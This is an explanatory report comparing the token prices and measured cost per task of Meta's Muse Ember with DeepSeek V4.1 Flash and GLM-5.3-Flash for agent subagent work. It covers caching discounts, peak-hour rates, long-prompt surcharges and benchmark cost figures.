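# Muse Ember's price compared with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash

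## The three models and how their use is billed

On 9 November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember, a small language model that it sells to software developers for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as a model for the steps that AI agents repeat many times. An agent is a program that runs a language model in stages. The model outputs a request for something like a file or a web search, the program carries out the request, and the model uses the result to produce the next step. Meta's examples are tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database query), routing (deciding which model or procedure should handle an incoming request) and extraction (pulling particular facts, say renewal dates, out of documents). Meta also includes small parts of larger coding jobs and reading long documents.

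Ember is priced near the bottom of the market. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, placed it in the same category as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which cost the same for shorter prompts. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's large model from the same week, costs eighty times as much. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, both Chinese models, compete with Ember for the same cheap work. For most of the week, their list prices differ from Ember's by cents per million tokens, so comparing what an agent would cost to run on each model requires knowing how many tokens of each kind it uses.

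### What an agent session adds to the bill

Models read and write text in units called tokens, and companies charge by the token. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

For example, an agent might have to find out why a program fails one of its tests. The numbers here are invented to keep the sums easy. The first request contains 10,000 tokens of general instructions, tool descriptions and the user's question. The model answers with 500 tokens, partly reasoning and partly a command to open a file. The agent program opens the file, which contains 2,000 tokens of code. No information carries over between requests, so the agent program has to resend the first 10,000 tokens along with the model's answer and the code. The second request is therefore 12,500 tokens long. If each step adds the same amount, the third is 15,000 tokens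 long, and so on.

| Turn | Input sent | Of which cached | Of which fresh | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 20 | 57,500 | 55,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| All 20 turns | 675,000 | 617,500 | 57,500 | 10,000 |

Fresh input is text that the service has not recently processed, and it is billed at the full input price. Cached input is text repeated from an earlier request. A model computes intermediate values for every token it processes, and the service can store those values and reuse them when a later request opens with the same text. Reusing them takes far less work than recomputing them, and companies pass on much of the saving. When DeepSeek introduced caching in August 2024, it gave the reason that users in a conversation of several turns keep re-entering what came before. By the end of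 the session above, 91% of all the input has been cached.

EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) gives Meta's rate for cached input as $0.004 per million tokens, one twenty-fifth of the rate for fresh input. At Ember's prices, the whole session costs about 1.3 cents, compared with a little over 7 cents without a cache. The saving grows with the length of the repeated text. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the example of an agent that rereads the same 500,000 tokens in 100 requests. Those 50 million cached tokens cost about 15 cents on DeepSeek's model outside peak hours, compared with $7.50 at the fresh rate. The discount applies only if the stored values are still available and the opening of the request matches. If an agent program rewrites its instructions halfway through a session,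 everything after the change is billed at the full rate.

In the example, the model's 10,000 output tokens are under 2% of the total traffic but more than a third of the bill. Output includes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, whether or not the user sees it. Most current services let the developer control the amount of reasoning through a reasoning effort setting, with steps such as medium, high, xhigh and max. If a higher setting doubled the output in the example, it would add at least half a cent, twice the cost of all the cached reading. In Meta's launch chart, which shows the average amount spent on tokens per benchmark task, Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.092 a task at medium effort and $0.411 at max, under the same price list.

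### Why cheap calls matter to a planning model

Developers often have an agent use more than one model. A large model plans the work and hands small, well-defined steps to cheaper models, which act as subagents. For example, to find out how forty supplier contracts treat late delivery, the large model decides what to look for and writes a short brief. Forty subagents each read one contract and return a paragraph. The large model reads only those paragraphs, so nearly all of the reading is billed at the subagents' lower price.

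Meta sells models for both roles. It recommends Muse Wonder for harder problems. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Wonder at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens from its release on 12 October 2026, which is forty times Ember's price for both input and output. The twenty-turn session would cost about 55 cents on Wonder if it used the same number of tokens. A company that runs 100,000 such sessions a month would pay about $55,000 with Wonder and about $1,300 with Ember.

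Assuming equal token counts is generous to weaker models, which may need more turns to finish or return a wrong paragraph that the planning model does not catch. That can mean paying for the step twice or acting on a mistake, so a subagent has to be reliable at its narrow job as well as cheap. Saoud Rizwan, the founder of the coding-agent company Cline, said in Meta's announcement that Ember "excels at" subagent work such as coding and document analysis, but he gave no figures, and Cline was one of Meta's launch partners.

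### What the developers have published

Ember is proprietary, so Meta keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and sells access to the model. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists four ways to reach it: the Meta Model API, Meta's own Muse Code, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai put their weights online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them with almost no conditions. A developer who dislikes DeepSeek's prices, or does not want to send it data, can look for another company that runs the same model.

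The two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, are mixture-of-experts models. They split much of their network into many smaller blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The computation per token therefore depends mainly on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on all its parameters.

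DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash, which uses an unusual version of this design, on 10 September. Of its 552 billion parameters, 8 billion are active when the model reads a token and 16 billion when it writes one. That suits agents, which read much more than they write even after caching has removed most of the repetition. DeepSeek also shrank the stored values behind cached input to a quarter of the previous generation's fast chip memory use and an eighth of its disk use. The company said it did this because charges for cached input often make up a large share of what an agent costs.

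Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that developers had already used the model as "Ox Alpha" when Z.ai first tested it anonymously. gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that it has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. It therefore needs a good deal less storage than DeepSeek's model but somewhat more computation per token. Z.ai also reduced the space needed to store cached input to less than a quarter of what its earlier GLM-5.3 needs.

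| | Muse Ember | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
| Released | 9 November 2026 | 10 September 2026, revised 17 October | 26 August 2026 |
| Parameters | not published | 552 billion | 320 billion |
| Active per token | not published | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 18 billion |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
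| Input | text, images, audio, video | text, images | text, images |
| Licence | proprietary | MIT | MIT |

The context window, the most text that a model can take into account at once, does not differ meaningfully among the three. However, Meta triples all of Ember's rates for any request with more than 200,000 input tokens, so a long document can cost much more to process than the headline price suggests. On paper, Ember has an advantage in input types, because Meta states that it takes audio and video as well as text and images. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, shows only text and images.

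The limits on a single answer are harder to compare. Meta lists a limit of 524,288 tokens for Ember. Inferse's *DeepSeek Flash Latest* (2026), a third-party catalogue, gives 943,718 for DeepSeek's model. That is almost exactly nine tenths of the context window, and ModelIndex.ai gives the same figure for Muse Wonder, a different company's model, so it looks more like a cataloguing rule than a limit DeepSeek chose. gen-ai.news gives no limit for GLM-5.3-Flash. These limits matter little for subagents, whose answers usually run to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

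### The revision labelled 1017

DeepSeek's model sometimes appears in price lists and test results with the suffix "1017". The suffix stands for 17 October, when DeepSeek replaced the September version with an updated one. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) describes the new version as an update of V4.1 Flash, not a separate model family. Its weights are also online, again under the MIT licence.

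In its note on the revision, DeepSeek (2026) reported better benchmark results, faster completion of tasks and shorter outputs. Shorter outputs make the model cheaper to use, since its price did not change. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026), a page on a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to the companies running the models, lists the same off-peak rates that Franzen found in September. OpenRouter also notes that DeepSeek serves the revision under the general name `deepseek-flash`, so anyone who has called that name since mid-October has been using 1017, perhaps without noticing. Costs and scores measured in September are for the older version, and they probably make the model look somewhat worse and more expensive to use than it was when Ember was released.

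### The comparison Meta chose

Meta's launch charts compare Ember with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna but include neither Chinese model. Meta says Ember gives more intelligence per dollar than Haiku or Luna at any reasoning setting.

The announcement also claims that on the full leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, "no model scores higher for less per task". The claim would cover DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models too, but it could be true even if another model scored a little lower at half the cost, which many developers would prefer for routing or extraction, or scored much higher and cost slightly more, which might suit a hard coding step. A developer choosing a subagent needs to know whether V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash is such a model, for which kinds of work Ember is the cheapest of the three, and how much quality they would give up or gain by choosing it.

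## Published prices and what typical work would cost

For requests of up to 200,000 input tokens, Ember has the lowest list price of the three models for uncached input and ties with GLM-5.3-Flash for the lowest output price. DeepSeek charges less for cached input, but only outside its peak hours. Above 200,000 tokens, Meta triples all of Ember's rates, and DeepSeek's model is cheaper at any hour.

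The table gives list prices in US dollars per million tokens. It includes the two American models Meta chose for its own comparison and two others whose output costs less than Ember's.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, up to 200,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| Muse Ember, above 200,000 | $0.30 | $0.012 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |
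| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, above 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, up to 272,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, above 272,000 | $0.20 | – | $0.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| MiMo-V2.5 Flash (September) | $0.10 | – | $0.30 |

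EconoTimes took Ember's rates from Meta's API listing the day after the release. Digital Matters' *GLM-5.3-Flash vs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) copied the Chinese models' prices, which are more recent, from Z.ai's and DeepSeek's price pages on 30 November. Artificial Analysis's page *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists an 80% discount on cached input, which works out to the same $0.03. Customers in China pay DeepSeek in yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the off-peak rates as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for fresh input and 4 yuan for output. These match the dollar prices at 6.67 yuan to the dollar, so Chinese customers get no separate discount.

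### The claim that Ember costs less than the competition

Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the two competitors in Meta's own charts, have the same headline prices as Ember does for short prompts. This contradicts the launch-day article *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026), which said Ember "costs significantly less than the competition".

OpenAI had set that price seven weeks earlier, when it released Luna on 22 September. Luna cost half as much for input as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, and less than half as much for output (Willison, 2026). Anthropic matched the price on 7 October with Haiku 5.5, whose predecessor had cost ten times as much. By the time Meta released Ember, $0.10 and $0.50 were the going rate for an American company's small model. OpenAI had charged less for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano, which it sold at $0.05 and $0.40 in August 2025.

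Deutscher's article reports that Ember matched Haiku's score "at about a third the price", but she probably wasn't referring to list prices, since the two models' headline prices are identical. Meta wrote of a third of the cost, meaning the cost per task, which also depends on how many tokens each model used. Most of a gap that size must therefore come from something other than list prices.

Ember undercuts the American models on cached input, at $0.004 per million tokens against $0.01. This saves nothing on a single question and answer, but it can save a good deal for an agent that rereads its own history at every step. Haiku's disadvantage is slightly larger than the table shows because Anthropic also charges for putting text into the cache. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.125 per million tokens for storing a short prompt for five minutes, a quarter more than reading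 it without storing it, and $0.20 for storing it for an hour.

The claim is closer to the truth when Ember is compared with the Chinese models. Ember's fresh input costs a third less than either of theirs. Its output costs a sixth less than DeepSeek's off-peak output and the same as GLM's. For cached input, GLM costs seven and a half times as much as Ember, and DeepSeek costs a quarter less. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a post by a company that sells access to AI models, argued in October that cached input was the only area where DeepSeek still clearly beat Luna on price. Meta has removed most of that advantage, since Ember's cached rate is only a third higher than DeepSeek's, while Luna's is more than three times as high.

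### Cheaper offers and their conditions

One of the models that undercut Ember is Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3, a larger model that Meta's *Muse Spark* lists at two sets of prices. The standard rates are $1.25 for fresh input and $4.25 for output. The Contributor rates are $0.10 and $0.20, so a developer can buy output from the larger model for less than half of what Ember's costs. In return for the discount, Meta may train future models on the developer's prompts and the answers to them, according to *Models*, a page of its developer documentation.

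The contributor discount may be a good deal for a hobby project, but a company that wants to process its customers' contracts often has no right to accept the terms. Contributor access is also slow for large jobs. LiteLLM, which makes a tool that connects programs to many companies' models, gives the limit in *Day 0 support* as 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 at the standard rates. At the contributor limit, a million requests would take almost seven days. Meta applies the limit to a whole team, so creating more access keys does not help. LiteLLM adds that the discount has no announced end date.

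The price table that Franzen compiled in September lists no such condition for MiMo-V2.5 Flash, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The model costs the same as Ember for fresh input and 40% less for output. Xiaomi released a successor, MiMo v2.6 Flash, on 21 September, so new customers may no longer pay the older model's price, but it gives an idea of how low prices in this market go.

Anthropic offers a different kind of discount, halving Haiku's input and output prices for work sent through its Batch API, which handles jobs that do not need an immediate answer. For short prompts, that brings the price to $0.05 for input and $0.25 for output. A company sorting many documents overnight could therefore use Haiku at half of Ember's list price, although Haiku is one of the two rivals that Meta says Ember beats on value.

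When Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it charged half price: $0.075 for fresh input, $0.015 for cached input and $0.25 for output, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026). At those rates GLM would have been cheaper than Ember for both fresh input and output. By 30 November Z.ai's page showed the full prices, so a comparison that still uses the August prices ranks the two models in the wrong order. Z.ai still does not charge for keeping text in its cache, but it labels the storage "Limited-time Free", so it may charge later.

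DeepSeek's prices have also changed. Yotta Labs notes that V4.1 Flash costs less than the model it replaced in every price category, and that fresh input at peak fell from $0.44 to $0.30 per million tokens. But the company's plans can change quickly. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would send all requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash and bill them at the lower rates. It dropped the plan before that date, and V4 Pro customers kept paying the old prices.

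### The 200,000-token threshold

Ember's higher rates for long requests apply to the whole request, including the part below the threshold. Reading 200,000 tokens of fresh input costs 2 cents on Ember, and one more token raises that to 6 cents. Either request costs 3 cents on GLM, or on DeepSeek's model off-peak, because Z.ai and DeepSeek list a single rate for all lengths.

Two hundred thousand tokens is about 150,000 words, or a book of some 500 pages. Few extraction or routing calls come close to that length, but long agent sessions do. Cached tokens are still input tokens, so on the natural reading of Meta's rule, a request with 195,000 cached tokens and 6,000 new ones exceeds the 200,000-token threshold.

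Other companies also charge more for long prompts, and Anthropic's increase is much steeper than Meta's. Haiku's rates rise fivefold above 100,000 tokens. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that Luna's input price doubles and its output price rises by half above 272,000 tokens. The cheapest American model therefore depends on the length of the prompt. Between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, Ember and Luna both charge a fifth of Haiku's price for fresh input. Between 200,000 and 272,000, Luna costs a third as much as Ember. Above 272,000, Luna is still cheaper than Ember for both fresh input and output.

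### DeepSeek's peak hours

DeepSeek doubles all its rates during Chinese working hours. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the peak as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday (9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing). Digital Matters adds that Chinese public holidays count as off-peak.

The double rate therefore applies for seven hours a day on five days, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. A service whose traffic is spread evenly across the week pays it for 21% of its work, so its average bill is 21% above the off-peak one. For such a service, DeepSeek's model costs an average of about $0.18 for fresh input, $0.0036 for cached input and $0.73 for output.

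Few businesses have traffic that even, so location matters. In winter, peak hours on the US East Coast are 8 to 11 p.m. and 1 to 5 a.m., so an office there can use DeepSeek's model all day at the low rate but pays double for overnight jobs that run in those hours. In Berlin, the second peak period runs from 7 to 11 a.m., so a team that works from nine to five pays peak rates for two hours out of eight, and 25% more than the off-peak price on average. A team in Beijing that works from nine to six pays peak rates for seven hours out of nine. Its average price is almost 80% above the off-peak price, and well above Ember's for all three kinds of token.

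### Three jobs priced

With token counts in millions and prices per million, the bill for any job is:

cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Three invented jobs show how the mix of tokens changes the result. The first is a million extraction calls, each with 2,000 fresh input tokens (about three pages of text) and 200 output tokens. The second is a coding session with 10 million cached input tokens, 0.5 million fresh and 0.2 million output tokens. It could consist of 150 requests averaging 70,000 input tokens, all under 200,000 tokens. The third is a long-document job of a hundred requests, each with 300,000 input tokens, for a total of 28 million cached, 2 million fresh and 0.2 million output tokens. A legal team might use it to ask a hundred successive questions about the same files.

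| | A million extraction calls | Coding session | Long-document job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $300 | $0.19 | $1.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $400 | $0.48 | $1.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $420 | $0.23 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, spread evenly over the week | $508 | $0.27 | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $840 | $0.45 | $1.01 |

Extraction is Ember's best case. The job uses 2,000 million fresh input tokens and 200 million output tokens, which cost $300 on Ember ($200 for input and $100 for output) and $400 on GLM ($300 and $100). DeepSeek's model costs $420 ($300 and $120) even at its low rate, 40% more than Ember. Among the other models, Haiku and Luna also cost $300, and MiMo-V2.5 Flash costs $260. Muse Spark costs $240 at the Contributor rates, if the developer can wait a week for the results. Haiku through the Batch API would be the cheapest, at $150.

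In the coding session, 95% of the input is cached, and the two Chinese models switch order, with DeepSeek's now cheaper than GLM. Ember costs 19 cents, of which 4 are for cached input, 5 for fresh input and 10 for output. GLM's cached input alone costs 30 cents. DeepSeek's costs 3 cents, but its higher prices for fresh input and output make its total slightly less than 4 cents higher than Ember's. A company that runs 100,000 such sessions a month would pay $19,000 for Ember, $22,500 for DeepSeek's model off-peak and $47,500 for GLM. Luna would cost $25,000, more than Ember or DeepSeek's model, because its cached input is more expensive.

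In a smaller example from Digital Matters, caching also reverses which Chinese model is cheaper. A thousand tasks with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each cost $4.00 on GLM and $4.20 on DeepSeek's model off-peak if nothing is cached. If 80% of the input is cached, they cost $2.08 on GLM and $1.85 on DeepSeek's model. Ember would cost $3.00 without caching and $1.46 with it. GLM is cheaper than DeepSeek's model only when a job has fewer than about four cached tokens per output token, which is rare for an agent that takes more than a few steps.

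Every request in the long-document job is over the threshold, so Ember's prices for fresh input and output triple. DeepSeek's model costs less than half as much as Ember off-peak and is also cheaper at peak. GLM costs about the same as Ember because its high cache price happens to offset Ember's tripled prices. Luna would cost between $0.83 and $1.11, depending on whether OpenAI doubles the cached rate along with the fresh one.

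A developer who wants to stay with Ember could split the files in half and put each question to both halves, in requests of 150,000 tokens. The total input would stay the same, but all of it would be billed at the lower rates. The job would cost $0.41, less than on DeepSeek's model, if each request produced half as much output as the original, or $0.51, about the same as on DeepSeek's, if each produced as much as the original. Splitting works for a question such as which contracts mention arbitration, but not for one that requires comparing clauses across the two halves.

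### When DeepSeek becomes cheaper than Ember

Below the threshold, GLM can never be cheaper than Ember at these list prices, because it costs the same for output and more for everything else. DeepSeek's model can be, through its cached input. Compared with Ember, DeepSeek off-peak charges 5 cents more per million fresh tokens, 10 cents more per million tokens of output and a tenth of a cent less per million cached tokens. It takes 50 cached tokens to make up for one fresh token and 100 to make up for one token of output. DeepSeek's model is therefore cheaper only if

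cached input > 50 × fresh input + 100 × output

The coding session above has 10 million cached tokens and would need 45 million to meet this condition. The condition is far stricter for work spread evenly over the week, where cached tokens must reach about 217 times the fresh input plus 600 times the output. At peak, DeepSeek's cached rate is also higher than Ember's, so no amount of caching would make DeepSeek cheaper.

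Ordinary agent sessions seldom reach these ratios before they reach Meta's threshold. The 20-turn debugging session used earlier to explain caching has 617,500 cached tokens and would need almost 3.9 million for DeepSeek's model to be cheaper. If the session continues, the cached part of each request grows by 2,500 tokens a turn, and from the 69th turn each new request costs slightly less on DeepSeek's model than on Ember. Up to the 77th turn, the session as a whole still costs less on Ember, at 7.1 cents compared with 7.7 cents on DeepSeek's model.

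The 78th request, at 202,500 tokens, costs 0.39 cents on Ember, three times as much as the one before it, while DeepSeek still charges 0.13 cents. By the 80th turn DeepSeek's model is cheaper for the whole session, and the gap widens by more than a quarter of a cent with each further turn. As a practical rule for most agents, Ember is cheaper until the history passes 200,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's model becomes cheaper overall soon afterwards.

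Developers can keep a session below the threshold by having the model summarise its history and continuing from the summary. Suppose Ember condenses 200,000 tokens of history into 20,000. Writing the summary costs 1 cent. Rereading the history beforehand and processing the summary as fresh input afterwards add about 0.3 cents. Each later request then costs roughly 0.06 cents instead of 0.39, so the summary pays for itself after four requests. But the summary may omit a detail the agent needs later, and finding it again takes more requests.

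### What the sums assume

All these figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens for the same job. Real models will differ, partly because each developer has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic states that Haiku 5.5 uses about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5 for the same text, and Willison measured about 25% more on a long prompt. A difference that large between two companies' tokenizers would be enough to change some of the results above. DeepSeek's model would cost the same as Ember on the coding session if it used 16% fewer tokens of every kind, and on the extraction job if it used 29% fewer. On the long-document job, Ember would match DeepSeek's off-peak cost only if it used 59% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's model.

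These estimates also assume that the cache works equally well for each model. If a tenth of the cached input in the coding session missed the cache and were billed as fresh input, Ember's bill would rise from 19 to 29 cents and DeepSeek's from 23 to 37. DeepSeek charges 50 times as much for fresh input as for cached input off-peak, while Meta charges 25 times as much, so cache misses from a badly organised agent program add more to the bill with DeepSeek.

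Z.ai also charges 1 cent, in addition to tokens, for each use of its built-in web search, according to Adi. That is as much as 20,000 tokens of GLM's output, so if a subagent searches the web at every step, the searches could easily cost more than the model.

The cost estimates are most likely to be wrong about reasoning, especially for short calls. An output of 200 tokens has room for an extracted date but little reasoning. Digital Matters reports that developers can turn off reasoning on DeepSeek's model but not on GLM, which generates billed reasoning before every answer. Measured differences in output length are large enough to affect cost more than differences in list price do. In the extraction job, Ember's $120 saving over DeepSeek would disappear if Ember wrote 240 more tokens per call, or about 180 words of reasoning.

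## Measured cost per task

The earlier example jobs used the same number of tokens for every model. Artificial Analysis instead runs each model on the same tests and calculates the cost of the tokens it uses. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Ember at $0.14 per task at max effort, compared with $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and $0.58 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Ember also scored higher than either. This gap of more than four to one is much wider than the list prices suggest. For GLM, the price of cached input can explain nearly all of the gap. DeepSeek's figure is almost certainly based on its peak prices, so the same work would cost about $0.30 outside peak hours.

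### How Artificial Analysis calculates it

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced per-task figures in June, when it shifted its Intelligence Index towards agent work. For each benchmark, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens a model used by their prices and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the benchmarks, giving each the same weight as in the index:

cost per task = sum over all benchmarks of (weight × spending on the benchmark ÷ its number of tasks)

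If a model spends an average of 40 cents per task in one benchmark and a tenth of a cent per question in another, and each benchmark has a weight of 15%, the first adds 6 cents to the cost per task and the second adds about a hundredth of a cent. Long agent tasks therefore account for almost all of the cost per task, even though more than three quarters of the items in the index are short questions. The calculation includes both successful and failed attempts, so giving up early lowers a model's measured cost.

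The November results use version 5 of the index, which has nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete 657 workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer 100 questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to real open-source programs | 15% |
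| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 computing tasks from a command line | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete 70 scientific research tasks from a command line | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or decline to | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 difficult academic questions | 10% |

In six of the nine benchmarks, which carry 70% of the weight, the model uses tools. Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 turns per task in AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and up to 1,000 in Terminal-Bench-Science. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the agent program never summarises its history, so it resends the whole history at every step. Meta advertises Ember for much smaller jobs. The two benchmarks closest to tool calls and document reading, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, make up only a tenth of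 the index.

The token counts come from the companies that run the models, as they would on a customer's bill. The results therefore reflect differences between tokenizers, which the earlier estimates had to leave out. To account for caching, Artificial Analysis measures how often each model's service typically finds repeated text in its cache and combines that rate with the token counts, rather than using the amount of input that came from the cache during the test.

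The evaluator prices each model at either the developer's own rates or the median across all the companies that offer it. In July it used DeepSeek's own rates for an earlier DeepSeek model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) credited much of that model's low cost per task to a cache discount of about 98%, when most of the industry gave 90%. Ember's discount is 96%, and its price for fresh input is lower.

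DeepSeek charges peak and off-peak prices, and Artificial Analysis' pages show the higher, peak prices. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists $0.30 for fresh input and $1.20 for output. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, which covers the September version, also lists $0.006 for cached input. The November article does not specify which prices it uses, but a switch to off-peak prices between October and November seems unlikely. At off-peak prices, the same tokens would cost exactly half as much, or $0.30 per task. A service with traffic spread evenly over the week would pay about $0.36 per task.

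### The efficiency frontier

Meta published more precise figures, taken from Artificial Analysis' raw results, for Ember and the two American models. The table combines these with the rounded figures for the Chinese models and is sorted by cost.

| Model and reasoning effort | Cost per task | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, high | $0.073 | 21.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | $0.092 | 24.6 |
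| GPT-6 Luna, xhigh | $0.104 | 23.3 |
| Muse Ember, xhigh | $0.116 | 33.9 |
| Muse Ember, max | $0.136 | 35.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | $0.152 | 27.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | $0.159 | 29.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, xhigh | $0.248 | 34.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | $0.411 | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.58 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max | $0.60 | 33 |

A model at a given effort setting is on the efficiency frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if nothing else scores at least as high for less money. An entry in the table is on the frontier if it scores higher than every entry above it. Luna at high effort is on the frontier because it is the cheapest, and Haiku at medium because it scores three points more. Luna at xhigh is not, because it costs more than Haiku at medium and scores lower. Both Ember settings are on the frontier. After them, only Haiku at max scores higher, by 0.4 of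 a point, for three times the money. Ember's and Haiku's best scores both round to 36, which is why Meta could write that Ember matches Haiku's best score.

Neither Chinese model is on the cost-performance frontier. DeepSeek would still be off it at the off-peak cost of $0.30 per task, half the standard figure, because Ember at xhigh scores about a point more for $0.12. On this index, neither model is a slightly weaker but much cheaper alternative to Ember, a possibility that Meta's claim about the leaderboard left open.

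Meta's other claim, that Ember gives more intelligence per dollar than Haiku or Luna at any setting, is less well supported. Ember at xhigh scores 292 points per dollar and Luna at high scores 293, which is effectively a tie. The ratio is also a poor guide because a low price can make up for a model failing more tasks. Published results for Ember start at xhigh, so a developer who wants to spend less than 11 cents a task and can accept a score in the low twenties has measured settings to choose from for Haiku and Luna, but not for Ember.

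DeepSeek's model might fit there too at a lower effort. If its cost and score fell as Haiku's do between max and medium, it would score about 21 for 7 cents off-peak, close to Luna at high effort. That is only a guess, because effort affects models very differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, scores 58 at $10.04 per task at max effort and 35 at $0.98 at low. Even at low effort, Opus costs seven times as much as Ember at max and scores about a point less. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than Opus for a score well above Ember's, with 55 at $1.27 per task.

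### Price or token use

GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost almost the same per task, but for different reasons. Extending the 20-turn debugging session from the caching explanation to 75 turns, just below Ember's 200,000-token threshold, shows why. The amounts in the table assume that each model uses the same number of tokens. The last column gives the ratios that Artificial Analysis measured, except DeepSeek's off-peak ratio, which is calculated from its peak ratio.

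| | 20 turns | 75 turns | Multiple of Ember's cost at 75 turns | Measured multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 1.3 cents | 6.8 cents | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.2 cents | 27.3 cents | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 3.3 cents | 14.8 cents | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 1.6 cents | 7.4 cents | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Cached input makes up more of the bill as a session gets longer. On Ember, its share rises from 19% at 20 turns to 44% at 75. GLM charges seven and a half times as much as Ember for cached input, which makes up 82% of GLM's bill at 75 turns. Artificial Analysis describes cached input as "most of the cost in our agentic evaluations". If it makes up half of Ember's bill, GLM would cost more than four times as much as Ember for the same tokens.

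The size of the effect depends on which cached price the evaluator used for GLM. In August the evaluator listed a discount of 83%, which makes GLM's cached input about six times as expensive as Ember's. At that rate, the 75-turn session costs 3.5 times as much on GLM as on Ember, and longer answers or extra turns would account for the rest of the gap. If the $0.58 is based on the median price across hosts, the cached rate could be different. But price alone probably explains most of GLM's disadvantage, and a host with cheaper caching could remove much of it.

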